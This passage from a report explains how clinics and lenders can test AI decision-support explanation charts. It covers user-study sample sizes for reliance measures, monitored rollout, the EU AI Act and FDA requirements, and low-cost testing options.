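To pass, the real chart must lead to more right decisions than the prediction alone, the confidence figure or the shuffled chart, at the mix of right and wrong advice that the clinic expects. The experiment must also rule out a serious drop in RSR, and a nonsignificant difference doesn't rule one out. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. People corrected wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them. The difference was not significant, but its confidence interval allows for a true rate with explanations of roughly 32 to 44 percent. A hospital that can't accept a fall of 8 points would need a larger experiment.

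To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point change in RSR, a study needs about 375 judgments per group in which the user was right at first and the advice was wrong. If everyone judges 20 cases, half of them with wrong advice, and is right at first on half of those, each person contributes five such judgments. The study then needs at least 75 people per group, or 300 in all, and somewhat more because one person's judgments resemble each other. Few medical studies are this big. Jackson and colleagues excluded 222 articles from their review because they had fewer than 30 participants. Researchers need fewer people if everyone uses several versions of the tool on different cases, as the 63 clinicians did in the experiment on blood products.

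### Stage 4: monitored use

After a tool passes in an experiment, it should run silently in the clinic before doctors use it. It makes predictions for real patients, but doctors don't see the predictions. This reveals problems that don't appear in tidy test cases, such as missing entries, without putting patients at risk.

The clinic can then introduce the tool in a few departments, randomly assigning some to see the chart with the prediction and others to see the prediction alone. For each case, the system should record the model version, the estimate, the chart, the doctor's decision and eventually the outcome. Asking doctors for their own estimate before they see the tool's in a random tenth of cases would let the clinic keep measuring RAIR and RSR without adding a step to every case.

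Reliance may change as people get used to the tool. In one study in the review by Jackson and colleagues, clinicians' adherence to guidelines kept rising throughout two weeks of AI support. An hour-long experiment can't detect such a trend or show whether doctors stop looking at the chart after a month.

Outcomes also become harder to interpret once people act on the predictions. If doctors treat everyone with a high estimated risk and the treatment prevents strokes, a well-calibrated tool will appear to overestimate risk. Similarly, a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Recording who received treatment avoids part of this difficulty, as does comparing departments that use the tool with departments that don't.

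The tool passes this stage if patients in departments with the chart do at least as well as those in departments with the prediction alone, and if its estimates stay calibrated after allowing for treatment. The clinic should decide in advance what would make it switch the chart off, such as a clear fall in how often doctors correct wrong advice. A new version of the language model should go through the tests of the prediction and the contributions again before anyone uses it, and through the test with users if the charts change noticeably.

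### What official rules ask for

No major rule requires all of this. The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and many that count as medical devices, as high-risk. Providers must state how accurate these systems are, make the output clear enough for users to interpret, and enable human oversight, which includes helping users stay aware that they may rely on the output too much. People affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation of the system's role in them. The act doesn't require factor charts or an experiment to show that explanations improve decisions. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring and from August 2027 to medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, so providers need to check which date applies.

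In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much diagnostic software as a medical device. The law exempts some software for clinicians. One condition is that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. An unfaithful factor chart doesn't show clinicians that basis, even if it appears to meet the condition. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. For AI tools that do count as devices, a draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends testing performance in relevant groups of patients and planning how to monitor it after release.

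DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision support, comes closest to the tests with users. Its reporting items cover how far users agreed with the system, when and why they didn't follow its advice, whether the advice changed their minds, and what errors occurred. The guideline is voluntary and has no pass mark, but a clinic could use it as a list of what to record.

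### What a small organisation can do

Most organisations could carry out the first two stages. Testing direct answers on 1,000 past patients takes a few thousand short queries. Charts take longer. At the speed PRISM achieved with GPT-4.1-mini, 20 repeat runs for 50 patients would take about 26 hours of unattended computing. Collecting reliable outcomes is often the hardest part, but a clinic or lender needs them anyway to judge whether its current decisions are good.

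Testing people costs more, mainly because the participants have to be specialists. Schemmer and colleagues paid each participant €5.83 plus 12 cents per correct decision, which comes to roughly €1,400 for 200 people, before the recruitment platform's fees. An hour of a specialist's time can cost as much as 15 or 20 of those participants. Laypeople can be a cheap way for a developer to find confusing designs, but they can't show how a neurologist will react to a bar for hypertension in the tool's explanation.

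A clinic with 20 doctors could still run a useful test. Each doctor judges 24 past cases, 12 with the chart and 12 without, and the tool's advice is wrong in half of each set. If the doctors' initial judgments are right in half of the cases with wrong advice, the test yields about 60 relevant judgments for each version, enough to detect a fall in RSR of about 25 points. The clinic would probably notice a chart as harmful as the one in the worked example, where RSR fell from 70 to 40 percent, but would probably miss a fall of 10 points. Several clinics that use the same tool could pool their results to find smaller effects.

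An organisation that buys its tool can ask the seller for results from each stage, starting with calibration on patients or borrowers like its own and the comparison with the prediction alone. If the seller has only a survey of satisfied users, the organisation can run the first stage itself and switch the chart off until someone has tested it. Staff would then see the estimate, a list of the facts behind it, and how often similar estimates have been right. Links to sources need the same testing as charts, because the physicians who checked an AI's answers against medical guidelines still followed much of its wrong advice when a passage seemed to support it.
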